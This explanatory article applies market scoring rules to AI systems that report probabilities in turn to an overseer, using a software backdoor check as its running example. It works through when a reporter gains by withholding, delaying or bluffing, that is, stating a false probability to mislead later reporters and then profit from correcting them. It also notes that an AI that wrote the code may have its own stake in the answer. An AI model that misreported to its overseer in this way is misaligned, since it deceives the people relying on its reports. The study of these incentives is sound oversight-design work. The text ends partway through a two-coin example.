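# Withholding, delay and bluffing when AI systems report in turn to an overseer

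## How does a market scoring rule pay reporters who speak in turn?

A market scoring rule pays several forecasters who state probabilities for the same event one after another. Each forecaster sees the current probability and may replace it. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster earns the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the method in the early 2000s for prediction markets, in which people bet on elections, sales figures or launch dates and the price serves as a forecast. A forecaster who speaks only once can expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. But one who will speak again may do better by keeping quiet at first, or by stating a false probability and correcting it later, and researchers in economics and computer science have studied when that happens.

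AI systems can take the forecasters' place. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, write that it is increasingly common to combine predictions from several large language models, each with its own expertise, tools or data. In their design, every model reports once and attaches a wager. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) instead had three language-model traders with private information take turns under Hanson's rule for three, six or nine rounds, so that they could react to each other.

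Suppose an overseer, the person or institution that asks the question and uses the answer, wants to know whether a software update contains a backdoor. Several AI systems, the reporters, examine it. One reads the code, another runs it in an isolated test environment, and a third searches the developers' messages. Each reporter's findings are its signal, which no other reporter sees. The reporters state their probabilities in an order everyone knows, and each sees all earlier reports. Some reporters get more than one turn.

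### Scoring a single report

If the overseer pays a reporter the probability that it gave to the answer that turned out to be true, the payment rewards exaggeration. A reporter that believes "yes" with probability 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it reports 0.8, but 0.8 if it claims to be certain of "yes".

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces proper scoring rules to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly, and to John McCarthy, who in 1956 first stated clearly what property such a score must have. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest when the report equals the forecaster's belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Brier's rule gives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the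 report and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Waghmare and Ziegel write scores as penalties to minimise, while the literature on markets writes them as rewards to maximise. Changing the sign converts one into the other without affecting which report is best.

The logarithmic rule, which I. J. Good put forward in 1952, pays the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the true outcome. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the score is a loss that shrinks to zero as the report approaches certainty in the right answer. A reporter that believes p and reports r expects

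p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r).

The derivative of this expression with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r < p, zero when r = p and negative when r > p. The expected score is therefore highest when the report r equals the belief p.

A scoring rule can also set a training reward instead of a money payment. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic rule to train a language model. The model answered trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer on a scale from 0 to 10, which was rescaled to a probability. The reward was the logarithm of that probability if the answer was right, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it was wrong. After training, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy much better, including on kinds of question outside the training set. The researchers had to keep the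 probability slightly away from 0 and 1, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and a reporter that gave the true outcome no chance would face an infinite penalty.

### From one report to a chain

An overseer who pays ten reporters by a plain scoring rule makes ten payments and gets ten different estimates. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) considered the problem of merging such estimates largely unsolved, because the known methods each violate some reasonable-looking condition. A betting market produces a single estimate, the price, but it needs people willing to bet against each other. Rational people who care only about their winnings should refuse, because one side's gain is the other's loss and an offer to bet suggests that the person making it knows something. Hanson's solution was to let forecasters share one scoring rule in sequence. Anyone may replace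 the current report if they agree to pay the person who made it according to the rule.

In symbols, a reporter that replaces the old probabilities with new ones receives S(new, outcome) − S(old, outcome), where S is any proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule the payment is

b log(new) − b log(old) = b log(new/old).

Here "new" and "old" are the probabilities that the two reports gave to the outcome that came true, and b is a positive constant with which the overseer sets the stakes. Most of the research examines this version, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) gives one reason for its popularity. When there are three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic version ensures that a bet on rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday leaves the probability of rain on Monday unchanged.

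Take b = 1, natural logarithms and a standing probability of 0.5. A reporter that believes 0.8 and moves the probability there gains ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, the probability of the true outcome has gone from 0.5 down to 0.2, and the reporter loses 0.916. It expects 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. Other reports would serve it worse:

| New probability of "yes" | Payment if yes | Payment if no | Expected payment at a belief of 0.8 |
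|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.167 |
| 0.80 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| 0.90 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.148 |
| 0.99 | 0.683 | −3.912 | −0.236 |

Going from 0.8 to 0.99 adds 0.213 to the prize and makes the possible loss more than four times as large.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, who analysed the LMSR as a game, point out that the truthful reporter's expected profit is a standard quantity of information theory. It equals b D(new||old), where

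D(new||old) = Σ new × log(new/old),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. This is the relative entropy of the new probabilities with respect to the old ones. To compute it, take for each outcome the logarithm of the factor by which its probability changed, and average these logarithms with the new probabilities as weights. The result is how much worse the old forecast would do on average if the new one is right. It is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so a truthful reporter never expects to lose by speaking. Steps of equal size are not equally valuable. A justified move from 0.5 to 0.6 has an expected profit of 0.020, and one from 0.89 to 0.99 an expected profit of 0.081.

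Market platforms usually present the same rule as trading in shares. In the experiment by Galanis, a "yes" share pays 1 if the answer is yes, and its price rises by a fixed formula as traders buy. His setting corresponds to b = 100, so a trader who lifts the price from 0.5 to 0.8 buys about 138.6 shares for 91.6. If the answer is yes, the shares pay 138.6, for a profit of 47.0. If it is no, the trader loses 91.6. These gains and losses are 100 times the payments in the table.

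Suppose three reporters move the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.6, then to 0.9. If the answer is yes, they receive 0.470, −0.288 and 0.405. These add up to 0.588, or ln(0.9/0.5), the payment for a single move from 0.5 to 0.9. The totals match because the score for each intermediate report is paid to its author and charged to the next reporter, so it cancels. If the answer is no, the payments are −0.916, 0.693 and −1.386. The second reporter, which lowered the probability, makes a profit, and the overseer collects a net 1.609.

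For a chain of any length, the overseer pays a total of b log(final/initial), where "initial" and "final" are the first and last probabilities given to the true outcome. The overseer therefore pays a hundred reporters no more in total than it would pay one for the same final forecast. If it starts with equal probabilities on n possible outcomes, it pays at most b log n, which happens when the final report gives the true outcome a probability of 1. For a yes-or-no question with b = 1, the maximum is 0.693.

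If the initial probability is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the overseer may have to pay as much as 2.303 if the answer is yes, and no more than 0.105 if it is no. An overseer who believes the 0.1 expects to pay at most 0.325. Hanson identifies this figure as the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of the overseer's initial uncertainty. Reporters can also end up owing money, so in his earlier paper Hanson has each of them deposit enough in advance to cover the largest loss its report could cause.

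### Why the last report is honest

At its final turn, a reporter does best by reporting honestly, a result that Chen and Waggoner (2017) state as a lemma in *Informational Substitutes* and call well known. The reporter can no longer change what it earned on earlier turns, and the deduction for the standing probability is fixed because someone else made that report. It also has no later turn at which to profit from how others react. Its final report can therefore change only the score of that report, and under a strictly proper rule the expected score is highest only when the report matches the reporter's belief. This holds whatever the reporter did on earlier turns.

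"Belief" here covers the reporter's own signal and what it has inferred from earlier reports. If others have misled a reporter, it will honestly report a mistaken belief on its last turn.

If every reporter has exactly one turn, that turn is also its last. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) state in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* that reporting truthfully is then each reporter's best choice, whatever the others do. A myopic reporter, one that maximises the payment for its current report and ignores later ones, also behaves truthfully, moving the probability to its belief every time.

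The proof fails at the step about later turns when a reporter looks ahead and will speak again. Its report influences what the others report next, their reports become the standing probability at its next turn, and its next payment depends on how wrong that probability is. Hanson acknowledged in a note to the 2003 paper that his argument for honesty ignores this influence. He added that if the reports ever settle down, the final distribution should be the one that each person would also report to a simple scoring rule. That leaves open whether the reports settle, how long it takes, and how the overseer should interpret them in the meantime.

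### Alice, Bob and Alice again

In this literature, truthful reporting means moving the current probability to one's own belief at the first opportunity. Withholding means leaving the probability unchanged, or revealing only part of one's signal, to profit later. The simplest form of withholding is delay, in which the reporter leaves the probability unchanged on its early turns and reveals everything on a later one. Bluffing means reporting against one's signal to mislead later reporters and then profit by correcting their errors.

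The smallest game in which a reporter can gain by withholding, delaying or bluffing has two reporters and three turns, with Alice reporting first, Bob second and Alice third. Anunrojwong and colleagues describe even this game's equilibria as hard to characterise, and note that solving it was often the key step towards results for markets of any size.

Suppose the update is equally likely to contain a backdoor or not, and Alice and Bob each run a test that is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Alice's test comes out positive, so she puts the probability of a backdoor at 0.8. If she reports this truthfully, Bob can combine her finding with his own. His probability rises to 16/17, or about 0.94, if his test is positive, and returns to 0.5 if it is negative. Alice then has nothing to add on the third turn.

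If Alice withholds her finding, the probability stays at 0.5. Bob then moves it to 0.8 or 0.2 based only on his own test, and Alice earns her money at the end by adding her finding to his.

Alice could bluff by reporting 0.2. She expects to lose 0.639 on that first turn, which is 0.832 worse than if she had told the truth. If Bob believes her report, he moves the probability to 0.5 after a positive test and to about 0.06 after a negative one. Alice can work out his result from his report. She then profits by correcting his error, moving the probability to 0.94 if his test was positive and to 0.5 if it was negative.

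Bob has only one turn, so he reports what he believes. The third report is Alice's last, so it is truthful too. Only her first report is still to be determined. She can infer Bob's signal from his report, so the final probability reflects both tests whatever she did in her first turn. The overseer's expected total payment to the two of them is therefore fixed, at 0.319 in this example, and Alice can gain only what Bob loses. Whether Bob earns less when Alice stays silent or bluffs than when she tells the truth depends on how the two signals are related.

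### What counts as an equilibrium

Alice's best strategy and Bob's best reading of her reports depend on each other. Suppose that she reports 0.8 whenever her test is positive, and also half the time when it is negative. Bob, knowing this, works out that two in three reports of 0.8 come from a positive test, so he treats 0.8 as 0.6. She also could not fool him by always reporting the opposite of what she believes, because he would reverse her reports. For this reason, as Chen and colleagues observe, bluffing can be part of an equilibrium only if the bluffer acts partly at random.

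Most of this research uses the perfect Bayesian equilibrium as its solution. It consists of a strategy for each reporter and beliefs about the others' signals at every point of the game. No reporter can gain by deviating at any turn, given those beliefs and the others' strategies. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, wherever it applies.

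The words "at any turn" exclude empty threats. Bob might threaten to report nothing unless Alice tells the truth first, and in a weaker kind of equilibrium this could keep her honest. But if she withheld anyway, Bob would lose money by carrying out the threat, so he cannot plan to do that in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what Bob should believe after a report that the strategies never produce, such as 0.65 or 0.95 when an honest Alice could only report 0.8 or 0.2. An equilibrium must still specify his beliefs, since Alice may be tempted to make such a report. In one of their equilibria, Chen and colleagues have Bob take a number between the honest reports at face value and treat one outside their range as the nearest honest report, so 0.95 would count as 0.8. Their proof that truthful reporting is not an equilibrium uses a weaker definition that leaves these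 beliefs unrestricted, so the result also holds under the stricter definition.

Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, called these equilibria hard to compute and considered it an open question whether every prediction market has one. They therefore also analyzed myopic traders, who don't have to reason about each other's long-term plans.

### What the theory takes for granted

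The standard results rest on four assumptions about the reporters and the question. One is a common prior, which means that before anyone receives a signal, all reporters agree on how likely each combination of answer and signals is, and know that they agree. Bob needs this to infer from Alice's report of 0.8 that her test was positive. If he is unsure how reliable her test is, he cannot tell a strong signal from a weak one.

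Reporters are also risk-neutral, meaning they care about the expected payment and not how much the payment may vary. The reporter in the first example risked losing 0.916 to win 0.470, and a cautious reporter would risk less. Under a textbook formula for risk aversion, in which a payment x is worth −e^(−x), a reporter that believes 0.8 does best by reporting 0.67. Hanson mentions a remedy from the older literature, paying in lottery tickets so that a higher score gives a higher chance of a fixed prize.

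The theory also assumes that reporters care only about the payment and have no stake in which answer is true or in what the overseer does with the forecast. An AI system that had written the software update itself might well have such a stake, so the payment would be only one of its reasons for choosing a number.

Finally, someone must observe the outcome. Hanson limits his method to questions whose answers people can verify afterwards "with little controversy", because every payment depends on the probability a report assigned to the actual outcome. This condition is hard to meet in the backdoor case, where the overseer may be asking the reporters because it has no other way to find out.

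## When is it best for every reporter to tell the truth at once?

Under the LMSR, truthful reporting is an equilibrium when the reporters' signals are conditionally independent, meaning unrelated once the true answer is fixed. Chen and colleagues proved this and give the example of a batch of products made from either good or poor materials. Each product has a 1 per cent chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10 per cent chance if they are poor. Each buyer sees only whether their own product breaks. The buyers then state in turn the probability that the materials were poor, and a later test reveals the answer.

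Someone who already knew that the materials were poor would put the risk for each product at 10 per cent, however many others had broken. In symbols,

Pr(c_A, c_B | ω) = Pr(c_A | ω) × Pr(c_B | ω),

where ω is the true answer and c_A and c_B are the signals of two buyers, Alice and Bob. For someone who does not know the answer, the breakages are related. If good and poor materials are equally likely at the start, a product breaks with a probability of 5.5 per cent. Once Alice's has broken, the probability of poor materials rises to 91 per cent, and the risk for Bob's product to 9.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues show that such a link always exists between conditionally independent signals that carry information about the answer. It is also the reason why honesty pays.

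They consider the model suitable for questions where the answer is already settled but unknown, and where it influences what each reporter observes. Two tests of a software update for a backdoor fit this description if their errors are independent. Election votes don't fit it because they determine the answer.

The strongest results also require signals to be informative and distinct. A signal is informative if its probability depends on the answer. Signals are distinct if each leads its holder to assign a different probability to the answer, so that an honest report reveals which signal the reporter received. These conditions exclude only degenerate cases, since one can delete a signal that changes nobody's mind and merge two that have the same effect.

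### Bob's payment depends on how predictable his signal is

Since the expected total payment in the Alice-Bob-Alice game is fixed, Alice does best with the first report that leaves Bob the least.

Chen and colleagues first rule out reports that are wrong on average. Suppose again that Alice reports 0.8 after every positive test and after half of the negative ones. Bob knows her strategy, so he reads 0.8 as 0.6. Each time she reports 0.8, he can earn 0.105 on average just by moving the probability to 0.6, before he uses his own test. Alice could have kept that money by reporting 0.6 herself, which would have told him exactly as much. A strategy that minimises Bob's payment must therefore be calibrated, meaning that when Alice reports x, the answer is "yes" with probability x.

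With a calibrated first report x_A, Bob's expected payment is

H(ω | x_A) − H(ω | x_A, c_B).

H stands for entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. It is zero for a certain outcome and ln 2, or about 0.693, for a fair coin toss. The first term is the average uncertainty about the answer after Alice's report. The second is the average uncertainty after both her report and Bob's signal, so Bob is rewarded for the uncertainty his signal removes.

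A standard identity of information theory allows the same quantity to be computed the other way round. The amount by which Bob's signal reduces uncertainty about the answer equals the amount by which the answer would reduce uncertainty about Bob's signal. His expected payment is therefore also

H(c_B | x_A) − H(c_B | ω, x_A) = H(c_B | x_A) − H(c_B | ω).

The equality uses conditional independence: for someone who knows the answer, Alice's report is no further help in guessing Bob's signal.

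The last term, H(c_B | ω), measures the noise in Bob's own test, which Alice cannot influence. The other, H(c_B | x_A), measures how hard it is to predict Bob's signal from Alice's report. She computes that report from her signal, perhaps with some deliberate randomness, so it can't predict Bob's signal better than her signal itself would:

H(c_B | x_A) ≥ H(c_B | c_A).

An honest report reveals her signal and lowers the left side until it equals the right side. If signals are informative and distinct, any other strategy leaves Bob with strictly more.

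In the earlier example, the two backdoor tests are each 80 per cent accurate and the prior is 0.5. Someone who knows the answer can predict Bob's result with 80 per cent confidence, so H(c_B | ω) is 0.500. If Alice leaves the probability at 0.5, Bob's result is a coin flip to anyone who has seen only her report, and he expects 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. If she reports honestly, his result will match hers with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which lowers the uncertainty about his result to 0.627 and his expected payment to 0.126. Their combined expected payment is 0.319 in both cases, so Alice expects 0.193 if she reports honestly and 0.126 if she stays silent.

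### What a lie costs

The entropy argument assumes that Bob fully knows Alice's strategy. For truth-telling to be an equilibrium, Alice must also gain nothing by lying when Bob expects the truth. The table shows what Alice can expect after a positive test if Bob follows the reading rule from the previous section, taking 0.65 at face value and treating 0.95 as 0.8.

| Alice's first report | Payment for the first report | Payment for the third report | Total |
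|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 0.80 (honest) | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 0.65 | 0.139 | 0.037 | 0.176 |
| 0.50 (silent) | 0 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 0.20 (bluff) | −0.639 | 0.560 | −0.079 |

The bluff fools Bob completely, but Alice still loses money. Misleading him costs her 0.639, and she earns only 0.560 by correcting the probability on her last turn.

To show that no other number does better, Chen and colleagues use the fact that the payments for consecutive moves add up. An honest move from 0.5 to 0.8 pays the same as a move from 0.5 to 0.2 followed at once by one from 0.2 to 0.8. The honest Alice and the bluffing Alice thus share the first step. They differ only in what happens from 0.2 onwards, where the honest Alice adds her information before Bob adds his, and the bluffer adds hers afterwards. The cost of waiting comes to

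D(Bob's signal given her true signal || Bob's signal given her report),

where D is the relative entropy from the previous section. Alice knows that Bob's test will be positive with probability 0.68, while her report of 0.2 implies 0.32. The relative entropy between these two forecasts is 0.271, which is the gap between 0.193 and −0.079 apart from rounding. Relative entropy is never negative, so no false report between 0.2 and 0.8 can beat the truth. A report outside the range costs Alice money on her first turn and misleads Bob no further than the nearest honest report would.

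Truthful reporting is also the only equilibrium of this game when signals are informative and distinct. In any other equilibrium, Bob would expect more than 0.126 and Alice less than 0.193. But Alice can always secure 0.193 by reporting honestly on her first turn, and an equilibrium cannot give her less than she could secure by changing her strategy. The overseer owes her that payment however Bob reacts, and she can avoid losing any of it on her last turn by leaving the probability unchanged if she has nothing to correct.

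### Why going first pays more

The same formula applies if Alice and Bob have just one turn each. The first reporter expects 0.193 and the second 0.126. The gap is

H(c_B) − H(c_B | c_A),

the amount that one signal reveals about the other, known as their mutual information. When two signals partly repeat each other, the LMSR pays for the shared part once, and whoever speaks first collects it.

The advantage of going first is tiny for the buyers of the product. With equal odds at the start, the first buyer expects 0.0224 and the second 0.0218, because one buyer's experience usually reveals little about the next buyer's. At the opposite extreme, where all reporters hold the same information, Chen and colleagues describe the market as a race to be first.

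They also let Alice choose the order after seeing her signal. Her choice might then have revealed something to Bob, or it might have been worth holding back one signal but not another. In the equilibrium they find, she chooses to go first whatever her signal is.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, give a shorter proof. They show that a reporter who reveals a signal expects to earn the mutual information between that signal and the answer, given everything reported so far. Alice therefore compares what her signal reveals about the answer on its own with what it adds once Bob has spoken. The difference is

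I(c_A; c_B) − I(c_A; c_B | ω),

where I is mutual information. The second term is how much the signals reveal about each other to someone who knows the answer. Conditional independence makes it zero, so the difference cannot be negative. Revealing half now and half later doesn't help either, because the part Alice keeps back loses value when Bob speaks. This proof covers less than the original one in one respect: Kong and Schoenebeck assume that reporters may hide information but will not state a probability that contradicts it.

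### More reporters and more turns

Chen and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of reporters and turns by working backwards from the end. Suppose the order is Alice, Bob, Carol, Alice. Every reporter's last report is honest, including Alice's. Bob and Carol speak between her two turns, so one can treat them as a single reporter whose signal consists of both their findings. Given the answer, this combined signal is still unrelated to Alice's, so she faces the Alice-Bob-Alice game and does best to report honestly on her first turn. In a longer game, the same step applies to each reporter's second-to-last turn, then to each earlier turn in reverse order.

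The argument needs signals to remain conditionally independent given the answer as the game proceeds. They do, because Alice bases her report on her own signal and on earlier reports that everyone has seen. Her report may change what others believe about her signal, but given the answer, her signal and Bob's are still independent.

According to the 2010 theorem, truthful reporting at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium when signals are informative and distinct. Chen and Waggoner found a small exception. Alice and Bob might alternate for two turns each before Carol speaks. If Alice is honest on her first turn, Bob receives the same payment whether he reports on his first turn or his second, because Alice has nothing left to add in between. Chen and Waggoner therefore require only that each reporter reveal everything before the next newcomer's first turn. Carol still hears all that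 Alice and Bob know, and the final forecast is the same.

Many markets have no fixed last turn, so a trader can always come back. Chen and colleagues show that immediate honesty is still an equilibrium in this infinite game, and the only one that reveals all information after a finite number of reports. Any other such equilibrium would have a last dishonest report, and the same reporter would tell the truth on a later turn. The turns from the dishonest report to the truthful one again form an Alice-Bob-Alice game, in which the dishonest report cannot be a best choice. This reasoning does not apply to equilibria in which some information stays hidden forever.

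### Which assumptions carry the proof

The proof relies on the logarithmic scoring rule. Other proper scoring rules also reward reducing uncertainty about the answer, but they measure uncertainty in ways that generally lack the symmetry used to rewrite Bob's payment in terms of his own signal. Kong and Schoenebeck note that, for this reason, their proof does not carry over directly to those rules.

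Chen and Waggoner show that telling the truth at once can stop being the best strategy when the overseer replaces the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with another rule. Their example has a prior of 0.9, two conditionally independent tests with 80 per cent accuracy, and the quadratic rule, a version of Brier's squared-error score. Under this rule, an honest first reporter expects to score 0.030 and an honest second reporter 0.038, so waiting gives the higher expected score. Under the LMSR, the same reporters would expect 0.073 and 0.059. One negative test lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.69, and a second lowers it to 0.36. The quadratic rule gives more weight to the second, larger drop than the LMSR does. An overseer who replaces the logarithmic rule to avoid its unlimited penalties may therefore lose the guarantee of honesty.

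Conditional independence is sufficient for honesty but not necessary. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, an earlier version of this work by Chen, Reeves and colleagues, describes a game about whether two coins both landed heads. Alice sees one coin, and Bob sees the same coin with probability one half and otherwise sees nothing. Their signals are related even once the answer is known, yet Alice does best to report honestly at once. Bob never knows anything that she doesn't, so after her honest report he has nothing to add and earns nothing.

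The proof also relies on Bob giving Alice's report its proper weight. If he overreacted to honest reports, she might profit by provoking errors and then correcting them. Because of conditional independence, if he trusts that 0.8 is her honest probability, he can combine it with his own result by Bayes' rule without knowing what test she ran or how accurate it was.

These conditions matter only for reporters who will speak again. A reporter with a single turn does best by telling the truth under any strictly proper scoring rule, however the signals are related.

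### Are AI systems' errors independent?

AI reporters may be trained on similar data and share blind spots, in which case their signals are not conditionally independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight language models judge claims from five datasets. They measured shared error on the false claims alone, by recording which ones each model accepted. Because the true answer is the same for all these claims, this is a fairly direct test of conditional independence, which would imply zero correlation between two models' mistakes. The correlation was about 0.25 for the models' text answers and 0.28 for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activations. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation only somewhat. With one kind of probe, it was 0.36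 within families and 0.26 across them.

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, this doubles to 8 per cent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a much higher figure for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Correlations of this kind are harder to interpret because, if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, every "yes" outcome pushes all the errors down and every "no" pushes them up. Honest reporters with the two independent 80 per cent tests would show a correlation of 0.64 from this effect alone.

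When reporters' errors are correlated, honesty is no longer guaranteed, but waiting does not necessarily benefit a reporter. Suppose the errors of the two backdoor tests had a correlation of 0.25, whichever answer was true. The first reporter would still expect 0.193, but the second would expect 0.078 instead of 0.126, because its test would more often repeat the first test's result. Alice would then lose more by staying silent than she does when the errors are independent.

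## When does it pay to wait or to mislead?

Under the LMSR, a reporter with more than one turn can gain by waiting or by misleading the others when the signals are unconditionally independent, meaning unrelated before anyone knows the answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of an election. Voters decide separately, so knowing one vote does not help in guessing another, but together the votes determine who wins. In symbols,

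Pr(c_A, c_B) = Pr(c_A) × Pr(c_B),

where c_A and c_B are again the signals of Alice and Bob. Informative signals cannot be independent in this sense and also conditionally independent, and some signals are neither.

Suppose five managers will vote on whether to release a software update, and the overseer asks for the probability that a majority approves it. The votes are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Alice knows how one manager will vote, and Bob knows how another will. The probability of approval starts at 0.5. One known yes vote raises it to 0.6875, and one known no vote lowers it to 0.3125. For someone who knows two votes, it is 0.875 if both are yes, 0.125 if both are no, and 0.5 if they differ.

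### What a bluff earns from a trusting Bob

In the Alice-Bob-Alice game, suppose Bob expects Alice to be honest and Alice knows of a yes vote. If she reports 0.6875, she expects to earn 0.072 and has nothing to add on her last turn.

She could instead report 0.3125, as if her manager were going to vote no. This loses her 0.224 on average, but it misleads Bob, who then moves the probability to 0.5 instead of 0.875 if his manager will vote yes, and to 0.125 instead of 0.5 if his manager will vote no. Alice can tell from his report which case holds, and she expects to earn 0.316 by correcting him in the first case and 0.413 in the second. The two cases are equally likely, so she expects to earn 0.365 from the correction and 0.141 overall, almost twice what she would earn by reporting honestly. The overseer expects to pay the two of them a total of 0.158, which leaves Bob with 0.017.

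To get a general formula, Chen and colleagues split the bluff into an honest report followed at once by a second move to the false one. The truth-teller makes the first of these moves too, so only the rest matters for the comparison. If Alice holds signal a and pretends to hold ã, her gain from bluffing is

Δ = Σ Pr(b | a) × D(ω given a, b || ω given ã, b) − D(ω given a || ω given ã),

where the sum runs over Bob's possible signals b, ω is the answer and D is relative entropy. The last term is the cost of moving from the honest report to the false one, which is 0.296 in the example. The sum is what Alice earns on average by correcting Bob, 0.365. The difference is 0.069.

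This gain is positive because relative entropy is convex. If we average the first forecasts in several pairs, and average the second forecasts using the same weights, the relative entropy between the two averages is at most the average relative entropy within the pairs. Here there is one pair for each signal Bob might have, consisting of the correct final forecast and Bob's mistaken one. The correct forecasts, 0.875 and 0.5, average to 0.6875, which is Alice's honest report. Bob's mistaken forecasts, 0.5 and 0.125, average to 0.3125, which is her false report. By bluffing, Alice therefore loses the relative entropy between the two averages and gains the average relative entropy within the pairs.

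Independence matters because the same weights must apply to both blends. With independence, Bob's manager is equally likely to vote yes whichever signal Alice holds. In the previous section's two backdoor tests, Bob's test was more likely to be positive if Alice's was, so the argument fails there.

A standard identity, the chain rule for relative entropy, puts both cases into one formula. It turns the gain from bluffing into

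Δ = D(b given a, ω || b given ã, ω) − D(b given a || b given ã),

with the first term averaged over the answers. Both terms measure how much Alice's signal matters for predicting Bob's. The first does so for someone who knows the answer, and the second for someone who does not. If signals are conditionally independent, the first term is zero and the bluff loses money, 0.271 in the backdoor example. If they are unconditionally independent, the second term is zero and the bluff makes money.

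The managers' votes show how a link can appear once the answer is known. Suppose the update was approved. If Alice's manager voted no, the probability that Bob's manager voted yes is 0.8. If Alice's manager voted yes, that probability is 0.64, because a majority then depended less on Bob's manager's vote.

### Truth fails as soon as someone reports twice

Chen and colleagues conclude that with unconditionally independent signals, truthful reporting is not an equilibrium of any finite game in which somebody reports more than once. If Alice is that reporter, others speak between her last two turns, and everyone else is honest, we can again treat the others as a single Bob. Alice's signal is independent of their combined signal, so she gains by bluffing on the earlier of the two turns. This is true even if she is the only one who reports more than once and a hundred others have a single turn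 each. When there is no fixed last turn, the same reasoning rules out any equilibrium that reveals everything after a finite number of reports.

The theorem requires that a reporter's signal matter whatever the others have found. This condition holds in the vote because three votes remain unknown and either manager's vote could change the result. It would fail if some combination of the others' signals settled the question. The gain from bluffing can then shrink to zero, but it doesn't have to.

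Under a market scoring rule, a trader has reason to hold back only if she has a second turn, but in other markets a trader with one turn may hold back too. In their 2007 version, Chen and colleagues also examined the dynamic parimutuel market, in which the holders of winning shares divide all the money wagered. Alice trades once, and then someone who already knows the outcome trades. If she believes that an outcome has probability p, above one half, she moves the market probability only to p², so a belief of 0.8 produces a market probability of 0.64. Below a belief of about 0.71, she does not trade. She holds back because the later trader's purchases reduce what each of her shares pays, whereas under the LMSR later trades cannot change what a report earns.

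### Why silence leaves Bob the least

Bluffing is attractive to Alice if Bob trusts her, but in an equilibrium he knows her strategy. Since the expected total payment is fixed, she then does best with the first report that minimizes Bob's expected payment. Chen and colleagues prove that her best choice is to stay silent, provided that the overseer starts the market at the prior probability.

Their proof works by merging reports. Suppose Alice sometimes reports one number and sometimes another, and Bob's belief about her signal depends on which he sees. If she made a single report in place of both, his belief would lie between those two beliefs. Bob's expected payment is a convex function of his belief about her signal, so he would earn less at the in-between belief than he did on average at the other two. Alice can keep merging until she makes the same report whatever her signal, so Bob learns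 nothing from it. That report must equal the prior, because otherwise Bob could make money just by correcting it.

In the example, Alice's honesty makes Bob's information more valuable. His expected score is 0.072 if she stays silent and 0.086 if she reports honestly. His manager's vote shifts the probability by 0.1875 in either case, but the LMSR gives a higher expected score for a justified shift of a given size when it is closer to 0 or 1. The shift starts from 0.5 if Alice is silent, whereas if she honestly reports 0.6875, it starts there and ends at 0.5 or 0.875.

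Kong and Schoenebeck derive the result from the same comparison they use for conditionally independent signals. Alice earns I(c_A; c_B) − I(c_A; c_B | ω) more by revealing everything first than by revealing it last, where I is mutual information. The first term is now zero, so by going first she loses the second term, the amount the two signals reveal about each other to someone who knows the answer (0.014 in the vote). Splitting the disclosure doesn't help, since whatever part she reveals early would have earned at least as much after Bob's report.

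When two reporters have one turn each, the second therefore has the better position. Chen and colleagues also let Alice choose the order after seeing her signal. In the equilibrium they describe, she has Bob report first whatever her signal is, so her choice gives him no information about it.

If the overseer starts the market at a probability other than the prior, doing nothing is no longer best for Alice. She should move the probability to the prior, which earns her the value of that correction without revealing anything about her signal. If Bob's turn came first, he would earn that money instead.

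### Two coins

Chen and colleagues work out an explicit bluffing strategy for a small game. Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin and see only their own result. The question is whether both coins landed heads, which has a starting probability of 0.25. The same numbers apply to a backdoor that needs two separate components to work, if each is present with probability one half and each reporter can inspect only one.

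If Alice is honest, she moves the probability to 0.5 when she has heads and to 0 when she has tails. She expects to earn 0.144 with heads and 0.288 with tails, or 0.216 on average. Bob earns nothing when she has tails, because the question is already settled. When she has heads, he moves the probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1 and earns ln 2, or 0.693. He earns 0.347 on average, so together they expect to earn 0.562.

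But Bob cannot assume that Alice reports honestly. If he did, Alice could report 0.5 when her coin was tails. If Bob's coin was heads, he would conclude that both coins were heads and move the probability to 1. Alice, knowing that the answer is no, would then move it to 0 and collect an infinite payment. Honest reporting therefore cannot be an equilibrium here, as Chen and colleagues observe in the 2007 version.

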